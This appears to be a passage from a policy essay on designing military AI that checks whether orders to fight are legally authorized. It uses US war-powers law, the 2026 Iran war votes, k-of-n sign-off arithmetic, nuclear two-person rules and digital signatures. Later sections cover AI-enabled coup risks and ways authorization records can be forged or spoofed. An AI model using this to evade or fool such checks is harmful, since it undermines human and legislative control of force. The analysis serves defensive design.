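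A government can therefore avoid a vote by changing the legal description of a war without changing the operation. VanLandingham (2026), a law professor and former Air Force lawyer, writes in *The Burden That Should Not Be Theirs* that the Trump administration admitted that the Venezuela operation was war but denied that it was war "in a constitutional sense". VanLandingham argues that such reasoning produces orders that look lawful on the surface. A machine that took its description of an operation from its own chain of command would not detect that a vote was missing.

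Jack Goldsmith, who led the Office of Legal Counsel under George W. Bush, calls the office's opinions on the use of force "promiscuously permissive" in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran*. He wrote in Executive Functions' *Was the Iran Strike Constitutional?* that he did not know whether the American bombing of Iran in June 2025 was constitutional, because the constitutional law of war powers is "inscrutable".

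### The sixty-day limit and the meaning of "hostilities"

Congress tried to replace some of this uncertainty with deadlines in the War Powers Resolution, passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* (Anderson, 2026) explains that the president must stop using the forces within sixty days of the date the report is submitted or the date it is due, whichever comes first, unless Congress has authorized the operation. The president can take up to thirty more days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely.

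A machine can count sixty days, but it needs a definition of "hostilities" to determine when they began and whether they have ended, and the resolution does not give one. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* compares two readings. The House committee that worked on the law reported in 1973 that hostilities include a confrontation in which nobody has fired but there is a clear danger of armed conflict. Two years later the State Department told Congress that its working definition required American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". The committee's reading has the better claim because it comes from the legislature that passed the law, while the narrower one comes from the branch the law restrains. But an engineer could not copy the committee's definition from the statute, because Congress left it out.

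Libya showed how far the narrow reading could go. In March 2011 the United States joined a bombing campaign against the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, and President Obama reported it to Congress. When the sixty days ran out in May, the campaign continued. The administration argued that American operations no longer amounted to hostilities, for four reasons taken together:

- The mission was limited, and American forces played a supporting role in a NATO operation.
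- American forces faced little danger.
- The conflict was unlikely to escalate, because there were no American ground troops.
- The military means were limited, mainly to suppressing air defences and to drone strikes on particular targets.

The administration adopted this argument although the Office of Legal Counsel disagreed with it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved a text declaring that the operations were hostilities. A machine that relied on the president's lawyers would have needed a way to choose between their conflicting opinions.

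In November 2025 the Trump administration used a similar argument for its strikes on suspected drug boats. An official told the *Washington Post* that the strikes were not hostilities because most of them used drones launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to endanger any American. Just Security points out that the administration had reported the same kind of strike in September, and that the only plausible reason to report it was that it counted as hostilities.

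If hostilities exist only where American personnel are in danger, as the official argued, robots could fight abroad for years without starting the sixty-day clock. A process check based on this reading would pass almost any operation by an unmanned force, including operations by the machines running the check.

Presidents have also restarted the clock by treating each clash as a separate event with its own report, as the Reagan administration did during fighting with Iran in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. Brian Finucane, one of the Just Security authors, calls this "salami-slicing." A machine could find every report in such a series and still be unable to determine whether they described several short conflicts or one long one.

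### Funding and the authorization of 2001

The War Powers Resolution is much more precise about what counts as authorization. Under section 8(a)(1), a statute authorizes hostilities only if it does so specifically and states that it is intended as authorization under the resolution, so a law that merely funds a war is not enough. A machine could search for that statement, which Congress included in its 2001 and 2002 authorizations.

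But executive-branch lawyers do not fully accept this rule. Anderson reports that they argue one Congress cannot limit how a later one expresses its consent, and that section 8(a)(1) therefore creates at most a presumption. Some judges have also treated funding as a sign that Congress did not oppose a war. Mediafax reports that in September 2026 Republicans were seeking up to $73 billion for the war with Iran. If Congress approved the money without the declaration that section 8(a)(1) requires, a machine that followed the section would still find no authorization, while the president's lawyers could argue that Congress had consented by funding the war.

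The declaration settles whether Congress authorized force, but not against whom. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized force against the nations, organizations or persons that the president "determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. The text names no enemy or area and sets no troop ceiling or end date. Of the items listed in the German act, it states a purpose and little else. VanLandingham counts the authorization, still in force 25 years later, among the cases where Congress approved a war but failed to set appropriate limits.

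Successive administrations have applied the authorization to "associated forces" of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, including al-Shabaab in Somalia, although that phrase does not appear in the text. In 2014 the Obama administration extended it to ISIS, which al-Qaeda had publicly disowned that February. The administration argued that ISIS had grown out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which American forces had fought under the same authorization for years, and that a split between the two groups did not obviously end the war against both. During Trump's first term, officials suggested that the authorization might cover Iran because some al-Qaeda members had dealings with Iran. Anderson says most observers found this unpersuasive.

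To apply the 2001 authorization, a machine would need a list of the groups it covers. If the executive branch supplied the list, the machine would compare the president's order with the president's own view of who the enemy is. If engineers wrote the list, they would be deciding whom the country may fight.

### The war with Iran, February to November 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Congress had not declared war or authorized force. Trump reported to Congress on 2 March, just within the deadline, and the sixtieth day after that was 1 May. A machine could establish all of this from public documents.

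Whether the AI should have obeyed on the first day depends on which rule its designers chose. An AI that required Congress to consent to any war should have refused, unless its designers accepted the Justice Department's test and a forecast of a short campaign. An AI that checked only the sixty-day rule would have let the war go on until 1 May. Relying on that rule alone would be a mistake about American law, because section 8(d) of the War Powers Resolution makes clear that the resolution gives the president no power to fight that he did not already have. If the Constitution required a vote in February, the president could not lawfully fight for sixty days without one.

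On 1 May Trump wrote to Congress that the hostilities had "terminated". A ceasefire had begun on 7 April, and he claimed that American and Iranian forces had not exchanged fire since. His critics replied that the law also covers imminent hostilities, and that the United States had been blockading Iranian ports since 13 April. During the American Civil War the Supreme Court had treated a blockade as an act of war. Senator Tim Kaine's office argued in a letter that the blockade itself counted as hostilities and that both sides were still using lethal force. On 19 April an American destroyer had disabled an Iranian-flagged cargo ship with gunfire, and Marines had seized it.

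The administration described its later naval operation in the Strait of Hormuz, which began on 4 May, as defensive and separate from the original campaign. According to Brookings' *The Iran war and the War Powers Resolution*, it had not published its precise interpretation of "hostilities". Finucane suggested there that this interpretation might exclude operations that rely mainly on the threat of force, or in which American forces only return fire.

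The critics have the stronger case. The law does not require anyone to fire, and an armed blockade during a temporary ceasefire is clearly a situation in which fighting may resume at any moment. But a machine's decision would depend on the wording its designer chose. Shooting at a ship that does not shoot back is arguably not an "exchange" of fire, so a machine programmed with the State Department's phrase might have accepted Trump's claim on 1 May, while one programmed with the House committee's definition would have refused further orders that day.

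The fighting then gave the administration more occasions to restart the clock. The Jordanian news site الوكيل الإخباري published an Arabic translation of Trump's 10 July letter to Congress in *ترامب يبلغ الكونغرس الأمريكي رسميا باستئناف العمليات العسكرية ضد إيران*. In the letter, Trump mentioned earlier reports on military action that had begun on 9, 26 and 28 June, and gave notice of new strikes from 7 July. The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed* reports that the administration believed this letter opened a new sixty-day period. Anderson reports that Trump had also suggested in the spring that it would be "totally unconstitutional" to make him seek authorization after sixty days.

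Even if the July strikes started a new sixty-day period, with the report due on 9 July, that period ended on 7 September. By then the administration would have had to rely on a thirty-day extension, another restart or Trump's claim that the limit is unconstitutional.

Congress voted on the war more than a dozen times. These are some of the main votes on resolutions directing the president to withdraw American forces:

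- On 16 April the House rejected one by 213 votes to 214, and on 30 April the Senate rejected another by 47 to 50.
- In late June the Senate adopted a resolution that the House had already passed. The vote was 50 to 48, according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).
- On 23 July the House adopted a second resolution by 214 to 208, a count that comes from Báo Mới's *Thượng viện Mỹ bác nghị quyết chấm dứt chiến dịch Iran*. The Senate rejected a similar measure, as reported in Newsday's *House again OKs resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026).
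- In mid-September the House adopted a third, by 220 to 204.
- On 24 September the Senate rejected the House's July resolution by 49 to 50, according to Scripps News' *Senate rejects war powers resolution aimed at rebuking Trump over Iran war*.
- On 19 November, after Republicans had lost heavily in the midterm elections, the Senate rejected another House resolution by 48 to 51. CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate* reports that three Republicans supported it.

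The failed resolutions against the war do not count as consent to it. A machine that checks for consent should require a vote in favour of the war, but a careless designer could have it count the April resolution's 213 to 214 defeat as approval.

The June resolution is harder to classify. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had directed a president to remove forces from hostilities. Under section 5(c) of the War Powers Resolution, the president must withdraw forces if both chambers tell him to in a concurrent resolution, which does not go to him for signature. But in 1983 the Supreme Court decided in *INS v. Chadha* that Congress generally cannot bind the executive without giving the president a chance to veto, so many lawyers conclude that section 5(c) is invalid. The White House said the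 June vote had "no significance".

If the lawyers are right about section 5(c), Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to overcome a veto and stop a war it never approved by a simple majority. A machine could confirm that both chambers had adopted a resolution under section 5(c), but whether it then had to stop fighting would depend on a constitutional question that the Supreme Court has not addressed for this provision.

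### The determination that Congress required in 2002

In October 2002, Congress authorized force against Iraq by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate. Section 3(b) of the authorization required the president to send the leaders of both chambers a determination before using force or within 48 hours afterwards. He had to state that further diplomacy alone either would not adequately protect the United States against the threat from Iraq or was not likely to lead to enforcement of the UN resolutions on Iraq. He also had to state that the war was consistent with continuing action against international terrorists, including those behind the attacks of 2001.

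President Bush sent his determination on 18 March 2003, and the bombing began the next day, Washington time. A machine could have confirmed that the signature, recipients and date were in order and that both statements were there.

Whether the determination was right is a separate question. Bush's case against Iraq rested largely on its supposed weapons of mass destruction, and American inspectors later found no stockpiles of them. To test the claim about diplomacy in March 2003, a machine would have had to assess the intelligence on those weapons and guess what more inspections could achieve. That is a judgement on the merits, and governments at the time were divided over much the same one.

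A machine that checked only whether the president had made the required determination, and not whether it was correct, would not have missed a legal step, because Congress made the war conditional only on the determination. If Congress had wanted more than his word, it could have required a second vote after the UN inspectors reported. When a legislature writes "the president determines" into an authorization, a machine can check the condition more easily because it only has to confirm that a letter exists, but the authorization restrains the president less.

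In January 2020, almost 17 years after the invasion, the first Trump administration cited the same authorization for the drone strike in Baghdad that killed the Iranian commander Qassem Soleimani. Congress had allowed the president to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq". Until Congress repealed the authorization in late 2025, a machine that tested only whether it was in force would have returned yes. To test whether it covered the strike, the machine would have needed some view of how a threat from Iraq could justify killing an Iranian general.

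### Captain Smith's lawsuit

In May 2016 Nathan Smith, an Army captain and intelligence officer serving in Kuwait, sued President Obama over the war against ISIS. Smith thought the campaign was militarily and morally justified, but he believed that Congress had not authorized it and that by taking part he was breaking his oath to the Constitution. Unlike Lieutenant Watada, he obeyed his orders. He asked a court to decide whether the war had the authorization it needed, the same question a process check would have to answer.

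The administration argued that the 2001 and 2002 authorizations covered ISIS. The federal district court in Washington dismissed the case in November 2016 without deciding whether they did. It held that Smith lacked standing because he had not shown the kind of personal injury that entitles someone to sue. According to Anderson, the judge found this only because Smith did not base his claim on the risk of injury or death. She also thought the case raised a political question, because she would have had to review how the executive branch was applying the statutes to an ongoing campaign. VanLandingham quotes the court's view that soldiers have "no right, let alone a duty," to disobey orders merely because they question whether Congress authorized the campaign. In 2018 an appeals court ended the case as moot because Smith was no longer deployed.

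American courts have declined to decide such cases for decades, so engineers have no ruling on whether the 2001 authorization covers ISIS, when hostilities end, or whether the sixty-day limit binds the president. There is also no guarantee that a court would settle an unclear result while the machine waited. German judges took five years to rule on the radar flights over Turkey, but their ruling gave the next government a standard to follow.

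Anderson thinks American courts could still intervene. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide whether a president's actions violate a statute, even in foreign affairs. Courts have also suggested that they might act if Congress as a whole clearly opposed the president, and the June vote against the war with Iran could be evidence of such opposition. Common Dreams' *'We Are in a Constitutional Crisis'* reported in September that campaigners were urging Congress to sue and a Democratic congressman had introduced a resolution to make the speaker of the House do so. Soldiers probably have a better claim to standing than legislators, but they risk their careers by suing.

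### Records and interpretations

The German and American cases divide authorization in much the same way:

| Subject | Matters of record | Matters of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Whether the legislature voted, and when | Whether the operation needs a vote |
| Time | When the president reported, and when a mandate expires | Whether hostilities have ended or new ones have begun |
| Enemy | Any names in the authorization | Whether the authorization covers a group it does not name |
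| Place and forces | The ship's position, the number of soldiers and the ceiling | Whether a particular attack serves the mission |
| Emergency | Whether the government informed the legislature | Whether the danger allowed no delay |
| Withdrawal | Whether the legislature voted to end the war | Whether that vote binds the president |

The most important question is whether an operation needs a vote. If it doesn't, the machine need not check the legislative records, even though it could read them easily. The same problem affects the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow its models to be used for "all lawful purposes". In re Arkansas' *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, by a former CIA lawyer, argues that this phrase excludes very little, because few national-security practices are clearly illegal, courts seldom rule on them, and the test for unilateral presidential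 wars is "laughably toothless". A military AI instructed to obey only lawful orders would have the same difficulty.

Designers could avoid the hardest question, whether an operation legally needs authorization, by making the machine stricter than the law. It might refuse every attack abroad unless it found a specific authorization, whatever the president's lawyers called the operation. That rule would be simple to check, but unless the machine could recognize an emergency, it would leave the country undefended against a sudden attack, as in the depot example.

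A legislature can word an authorization so that a machine can check more of it against records. In May 2026 Tom Barrett, a Republican congressman, proposed authorizing the war with Iran while restricting the use of ground forces and requiring combat operations to end before August. A machine could have checked the end date against a calendar, but it would still have needed a definition of "combat operation".

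## Sign-off by several people

When records do not settle whether an order to fight is authorized, a designer could put the question to several people and have the machine count their approvals. This multi-party sign-off follows a "k-of-n" rule, in which the law or the designers name n people and an order takes effect once any k of them approve it, such as any three of five named officials. The machine does not have to define "hostilities" or test for an emergency, because the people who sign make those judgements.

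### What the signatures prove

Three genuine signatures prove that three of the named people agreed to the order, but the order may still be unlawful. Suppose the prime minister, the defence minister and the foreign minister all approve the depot strike in a country whose law requires the legislature to vote first. The order would fail a process check because ministers cannot consent on the legislature's behalf. Where the law itself requires signatures, looking for them is part of a process check. A machine would be doing this if it looked for the countersignatures on a South Korean declaration of martial law.

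Elected members of a legislature hear the other side argue in public, and voters can hold them accountable for their decision, whereas five officials can approve an order in secret, within minutes, separately by telephone. A legislature can also set the scope of a war in advance, as the Bundestag did with its limit of 700 soldiers and its expiry date, while a signatory usually accepts or refuses the order as it stands. A plotter would have to win over hundreds of members of the Bundestag to carry a well-attended vote, but only three people under a 3-of-5 rule.

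A legislature's vote to authorize a war becomes outdated. American presidents still rely on the authorization of 2001, and no member of Congress has to review it before the next strike. Sign-off requires fresh consent to each major order. A country could use both, with the legislature authorizing the war and setting its limits and several people approving the largest steps within them.

### Two ways to divide command

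Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) proposes two designs for future forces to stop one person from commanding a whole automated army.

In the first design, many officers each control a small share of the autonomous weapons. A leader who wanted to seize power would have to win over many of these officers, much as he would with human troops. Each officer can carry out small actions alone without delay, but a large operation takes longer because the orders must go through many officers, any of whom can stall.

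Dividing the weapons does much less to prevent an unauthorized war. Suppose 100 officers each independently have a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that all of them would join a plot is practically zero, but the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That officer could not stage a coup with a hundredth of the force, but he could fire a missile at the depot.

Under the other design, joint approval, large groups of weapons act only when several people approve. Larger strategic changes need more approvals, and a court might have a veto. No single commander, including the head of state, could then use a large force against a neighbouring country or parliament. The drawback is delay. If five signatories approve an order after 2, 4, 5, 9 and 30 minutes, it takes effect after 5 minutes when three approvals are required and after 30 when all five are. Requiring more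 approvals only for larger changes limits the longest delays to the most serious decisions.

If larger orders need more signatures, size has to be measured by political consequences. The depot strike starts a war with one missile, so a rule that counted weapons would require the fewest approvals for it. A designer could instead require more signatures for a first attack on a country at peace with the state, an attack outside the authorized area, or any use of force at home. A machine could recognize most of these from a map and a list of current authorizations.

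Letting a court veto an order would cause less delay than requiring its approval, provided the judges had a fixed time to object and the order proceeded if they didn't. But an order would then also proceed if someone had cut the court off so that it couldn't object. American judges would also have to accept a role they have avoided for decades.

### The arithmetic of k-of-n

A rule for signatures can fail in two ways: it can pass a bad order or block a good one. If each of n people fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k of them fail is

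P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not estimate how corrupt or reachable any real official is. An order needs approval from at least three of five signatories. Each has a 0.1 chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve a bad order, and honest signatories always refuse one. The chance that exactly three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.0081. The chance of exactly four is 0.00045 and of all five is 0.00001, so a bad order passes with a probability of about 0.0086.

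Now suppose all five are honest, but each has a 0.1 chance of being unreachable. A good order fails if three or more are unreachable, since at most two remain to sign. The probability of this is also 0.0086. Requiring all five signatures cuts the risk of a bad order to 0.00001, but then a single unreachable person can block a good one. The chance that at least one is unreachable is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

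These results assume that the signatories act independently. If there is also a 5% chance that one person controls all five, for example through threats or control over their appointments, the risk of a bad order under the 3-of-5 rule rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086, or about 5.8%.

| Signatures needed out of 5 | Bad order passes | Good order blocked | Bad order passes, with a 5% chance of common control |
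|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% | 44% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 5.0% |

If one person might control all the signatories, requiring five signatures instead of three lowers the risk of approving a bad order by less than one percentage point and blocks good orders 41% of the time. Requiring any five signatures from a group of nine reduces both failure rates to about 0.09% if the signatories are independent, but someone who controls all nine can still get a bad order approved. A designer would do better to choose signatories whom no one person is likely to control.

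Signatories can also fail together without conspiring. Five honest officials who read the same mistaken briefing may all approve the same bad order, and an attack that cuts one official's telephone line may also cut the other four.

### The two-person rule for nuclear weapons

The American military has used a rule like this for decades. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule allows otherwise. Each must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) treats it as a violation if a lone person in a restricted zone merely had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon. Competence matters for a military AI's signatories too,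 because one who could not tell an authorized war from an unauthorized one would add delay and very little protection.

Launching a Minuteman III, the American land-based nuclear missile, requires "launch votes" from two separate crews, according to Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force public-affairs article. The two members of a crew send one vote by turning their keys and switches together. At an older Minuteman site described in the National Park Service's *EWO Countdown*, the launch switches were 12 feet apart so that one officer could not turn both.

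The Air Force uses "nuclear surety" to mean preventing a launch that the president has not ordered, and "positive control" to mean being able to launch when he has. These two aims conflict in the arithmetic. Requiring a second crew supports nuclear surety. To maintain positive control, Wiese reports, several launch centres can override one that tries to block an authorized launch.

People also bend such rules when nothing is happening. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* relays an Associated Press report that twice, at bases in North Dakota and Montana, crews deliberately left the blast door of their launch centre open while one of the two officers slept. The rules let one officer nap, but only behind a closed door. An official who had to approve dozens of orders a week for an automated force might stop reading them.

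The two-person rule applies to the people who handle the weapons and carry out the order, but one person decides whether to launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president needs no agreement from military leaders or Congress to order a nuclear launch, and neither can overrule him. In 1974, when many advisers considered President Nixon unstable, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to route any emergency order from the president through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. Gronlund, Wright and Fetter (2018), in *How to limit presidential authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, point out that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene, so nobody knows what would have happened if Nixon had given such an order.

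In one well-known case, the decision itself may have depended on several people. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships were trying to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. By the usual account, which relies heavily on later recollections, the captain wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo but needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Arms Control Wonk (2020), a blog on nuclear policy, cites the B-59 as evidence that a three-person rule for the first use of nuclear weapons can work. The case shows how a single refusal could matter, but one success is little evidence of how often such a rule would fail.

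### Who should sign

Proposals to share the American president's nuclear authority have already worked through much of the question of who should sign. Gronlund and colleagues would require the next two people in the line of presidential succession to agree, normally the vice president and the speaker of the House. The president would choose the plan of attack, and either of the others could block it. They give three reasons for this choice:

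- The law already designates these people to take over the power to launch if those above them are gone.
- Both are elected, and the speaker is a leader of Congress.
- The president cannot fire either of them.

The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman prefer cabinet members for the sign-off. As Gronlund and colleagues describe their proposal, the defence secretary or a deputy certifies that the order came from the president, and the attorney general or a deputy that it is legal. Arms Control Wonk favours the secretaries of state and defence, because they are quick to reach and the Senate has confirmed them. Cabinet members also know the work, but a president could dismiss those who refused, and then their replacements, until somebody signed.

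This objection is close to decisive for a check on the president, and it is a reason to choose people from outside the cabinet. The vice president and the speaker are only partly independent, though, because presidents choose their running mates and the speaker often belongs to the president's party. Judges have secure posts and legal training, but a judge who had approved an attack could hardly hear a case about it later.

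The opposition has the strongest motive to resist an abuse of power, but a seat on the panel may not be enough. If three of five signatories belong to the president's party, they can satisfy a 3-of-5 rule by themselves. The rule could require at least one of the three signatures to come from the two opposition members. A president who controlled the three signatories from his own party would then still need one corrupt opposition member to pass a bad order. If each has the same 0.1 chance of being corrupt, the probability that at least one is corrupt is 19%. Without the extra condition, the order would pass every time. The condition raises the chance that unreachable people block a good order only from 0.9% to 1.6%. If the panel had just one opposition member, whose signature was compulsory, that chance would exceed 10%.

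An opposition leader might refuse to sign out of partisanship or because she thought the war foolish. Even if signatories are supposed to answer only a legal question, they could judge the war on its merits, because nobody can see why a person withheld a signature. The machine would still have no political role, since it would count the signatures without assessing anyone's reasons. But sign-off gives a few individuals a power over war that a constitution may assign to the whole legislature.

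Gronlund and colleagues would have the signatories decide whether the president is fit to give the order and whether the attack complies with the law on how wars may be fought. Neither decision covers whether Congress authorized the war. A process check would require the signatories to state which authorization covers the order, or that an exception applies.

Some American proposals involve Congress directly. *First use of nuclear weapons* argues that a committee of congressional leaders should have to approve a first strike, and that neither the Constitution nor *INS v. Chadha* stands in the way. That is doubtful, because the president could not veto the committee's refusal, which is close to the problem in *Chadha*. Gronlund and colleagues accept that the agreement of one or two leaders falls short of approval by Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation Limiting the President's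 Power to Use Nuclear Weapons* analyses a bill that would bar the president from launching a first strike without a declaration of war that expressly authorized one.

*The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* would bar spending on a first strike unless the president decided that the strike was in the country's best interests and the defence secretary had made a submission to congressional leaders in the seven days before it. The submission requirement has some exceptions. Representative Peters introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, and the House referred it to its committees on foreign affairs and armed services.

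### Orders that cannot wait

A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide how to respond, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most experts would therefore keep the president's sole authority when the country is already under nuclear attack, the Arms Control Association reports. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, an article in the *National Security Law Journal*, also considers this exemption appropriate.

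Gronlund and colleagues disagree. They think the Pentagon could reach two officials in the line of succession even within 10 minutes, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency continuously tracks them. If it could reach only one, that person's agreement would be enough, and if it could reach nobody, the president could decide alone. This fallback preserves the threat of retaliation, but it would also let a president regain sole authority if the other signatories became unreachable. An automated force that could act at home would need a stricter fallback, because a plotter could otherwise satisfy the rule by cutting telephone lines.

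Conventional weapons sometimes allow even less time. The frigate in the Red Sea may have seconds to shoot down a missile, so no sign-off rule could sensibly apply. A designer can define this exception as destroying an incoming missile or drone, or returning fire at an attacker who is still shooting. The machine could often identify these situations with its sensors, without having to decide whether the country faced an emergency. A strike on the launch site an hour later would need signatures. The Trump administration's description of its operation in the Strait of Hormuz as "defensive" suggests that governments would have an incentive to stretch the exception.

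Sign-off is most useful when a decision is needed within minutes or hours and the legislature cannot meet in time, as when the neighbour in the depot example is about to attack. A legislature could pass a law in advance letting three of five named officials, at least one of them from the opposition, approve the use of force for 72 hours. After that, the machine would stop attacking unless the legislature had voted to continue.

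The law would then require the signatures, and the machine could check them, the 72-hour limit and the vote without assessing the danger. This would be a tighter check than Germany's emergency rule, which leaves the first decision to the government alone. The officials could still misjudge the threat, and 72 hours is long enough to start a war that a later vote cannot easily end.

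## Verifying an authorization, and how it can be faked

To enforce a 72-hour emergency rule, a machine has to find the vote and the signatures, decide whether they are real, and match them to the order it has received. Engineers have built and tested parts of this procedure for other purposes, such as publishing laws and approving payments, but the full procedure for checking an order to fight is still only an idea.

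### The check, step by step

Suppose the legislature in the depot example has now passed a resolution. It allows ninety days of attacks on the neighbour's navy and on the depots that supply it, and it requires three of five named officials to approve any strike on land. On day 20 the order to hit the depot arrives. The machine would then:

1. Recognize that the order needs authorization. A missile strike on another country does, unless an exception applies, such as returning fire.
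2. Fetch the resolution from an official source, such as the legislature's own register, and not from the officer who sent the order.
3. Confirm the signature on the resolution, to establish who issued the text and that nobody has altered it.
4. Confirm that the resolution is still in force. Day 20 is within the ninety days, but the machine must also look for a repeal or an amendment.
5. Match the order to the scope, for example by comparing the target's coordinates with a list of the depots that supply the navy.
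6. Count the sign-offs and check that each one refers to this strike.
7. Return a result: authorized, not authorized or unclear.
8. Log the result with the time, the order and the version of each record, so that a court or a parliamentary inquiry can repeat the check.

Steps 2 to 6 each end in "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Any "no" makes the order unauthorized. Otherwise, any "cannot tell" makes the result unclear, and the machine follows its default.

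The machine can often skip Step 1, deciding whether the law requires a vote. If it finds a valid authorization that covers the strike, it doesn't matter whether the law required one. Step 1 matters only when the machine finds no such authorization. It looks like the hardest step, since lawyers disagree about which operations need a vote.

### What a digital signature proves

A digital signature depends on two linked numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a resolution, software first reduces the text to a short code called a digest. Changing a single comma in the text would produce a completely different digest. The software then uses the private key to turn the digest into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but nobody can feasibly forge a matching signature without the private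 key.

The machine also has to check that the public key belongs to the legislature. It relies on a certificate authority, an organisation that checks proof of identity and issues a certificate linking the key to its owner. Russell, a manager at the US Government Printing Office, compares the chain of trust to an Iowa driving licence, which traces back through the state's transport department to the state itself. Any such chain starts with a key that the machine's builders have to install and take on trust.

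The American government already publishes its laws with digital signatures. The Government Publishing Office (GPO) began with the public and private laws of the 110th Congress, which first met in 2007. Under GPO's policy, PDF files carry the digital signature of the Superintendent of Documents, which GPO compares to a handwritten signature or the wax seal on an older document. Congress passed its 2001 and 2002 authorizations of force as public laws, so a machine could look for a future authorization among these signed files.

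GPO signs the file as its publisher, so the signature shows that the text is unchanged since GPO issued it, but not that Congress passed it. GPO also explains that the signature does not carry over when a user copies text into a new document. An engineer who pasted an authorization into a database or a language model's instructions would lose the protection unless someone signed the copy.

### The enrolled bill rule

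In 1892 the Supreme Court had to decide what happens when the official text of a law differs from what Congress passed. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark*, importers objected to paying duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. They said that the text President Harrison signed was missing a section on tobacco-tax rebates that both houses had passed. If so, Congress had never passed the text that became law.

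The Court agreed that a bill Congress has not passed cannot become law, whoever signs it. But the speaker of the House, the president of the Senate and Harrison had all signed the final text, known as the enrolled bill. According to the opinion in U.S. Reports, courts must accept a text with these signatures as conclusive evidence that Congress passed it, even if the journals of the two houses suggest otherwise. Courts may still decide whether the law is constitutional.

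The Court's main reasons were respect for the other branches and the poor quality of the journals. It quoted a New Jersey chief justice who thought that clerks compiled them from "loose and hasty memoranda", and that anyone with access could destroy a law by adding a few lines or erasing a name. The importers replied that the presiding officers could then impose a law that Congress had never passed. The Court answered that this would take a conspiracy that also included the clerks and the committees on enrolled bills, which it called "too remote to be seriously considered". State courts were divided, and the list attached to the government's brief shows about twenty states where the journals could override the enrolled text.

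The rule gives designers a respectable precedent for a machine that accepts a properly signed resolution without reconstructing how the legislature voted, since American federal courts do the same. But the Court's reasons apply only partly to a machine. The judges feared that every justice of the peace would have to search old journals, whereas a machine could compare a resolution with the published roll call in seconds. A mistake about a war would also do much more harm than a mistake about tobacco rebates. It would make sense for the machine to check both the signed resolution and the roll call, and to treat the authorization as unclear if they don't match, since either record could be wrong.

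### Genuine, in force and true

A genuine record may no longer be in force, and even one that is in force may contain false claims. A signed copy of the repealed 2002 Iraq authorization would still pass step 3 because its text hasn't changed. President Bush's determination under that law was genuine and valid when he sent it, but no signature could show whether he was right about diplomacy.

A machine can establish with near certainty that a record is genuine, as long as nobody has stolen the private key. It can also establish that the record was in force as of the machine's last update. It can check whether a statement in the record is true only if it has an independent source. For example, a ship's navigation system can confirm that the ship is inside the authorized area, but no system on board can confirm that negotiations have failed.

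Laws can also change after the fact. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a legal record therefore needs both the date on which a provision applied to the act and the version in force when someone evaluated it. Suppose the machine approves a strike on 10 May, and on 20 May the legislature narrows the resolution with effect from 1 May. With both in the log, an inquiry can see that the check gave the right answer under the law in force on 10 May.

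### Five kinds of spoofing

The simplest spoof is a forged record, which step 3 should catch. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tested this defence on an AI agent that could delete files. A separate program checked every record before the agent saw it, and it rejected all 750 that were forged, altered, reused or unsigned. Leong cautions that fixed code should reject such records every time, so the result shows only that the program worked as designed and does not establish that it would withstand an attacker who adapts. The main remaining danger is a stolen key. A state can reduce this risk by keeping keys in secure hardware, cancelling certificates quickly, and requiring signatures from two separate institutions.

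A lapsed record has a real signature but no longer has legal force. To guard against this, the signed text should include an expiry date, and the machine should require a recent signed statement from the legislature's register that the resolution is still in force. The machine should also not replace a newer version of the resolution with an older one.

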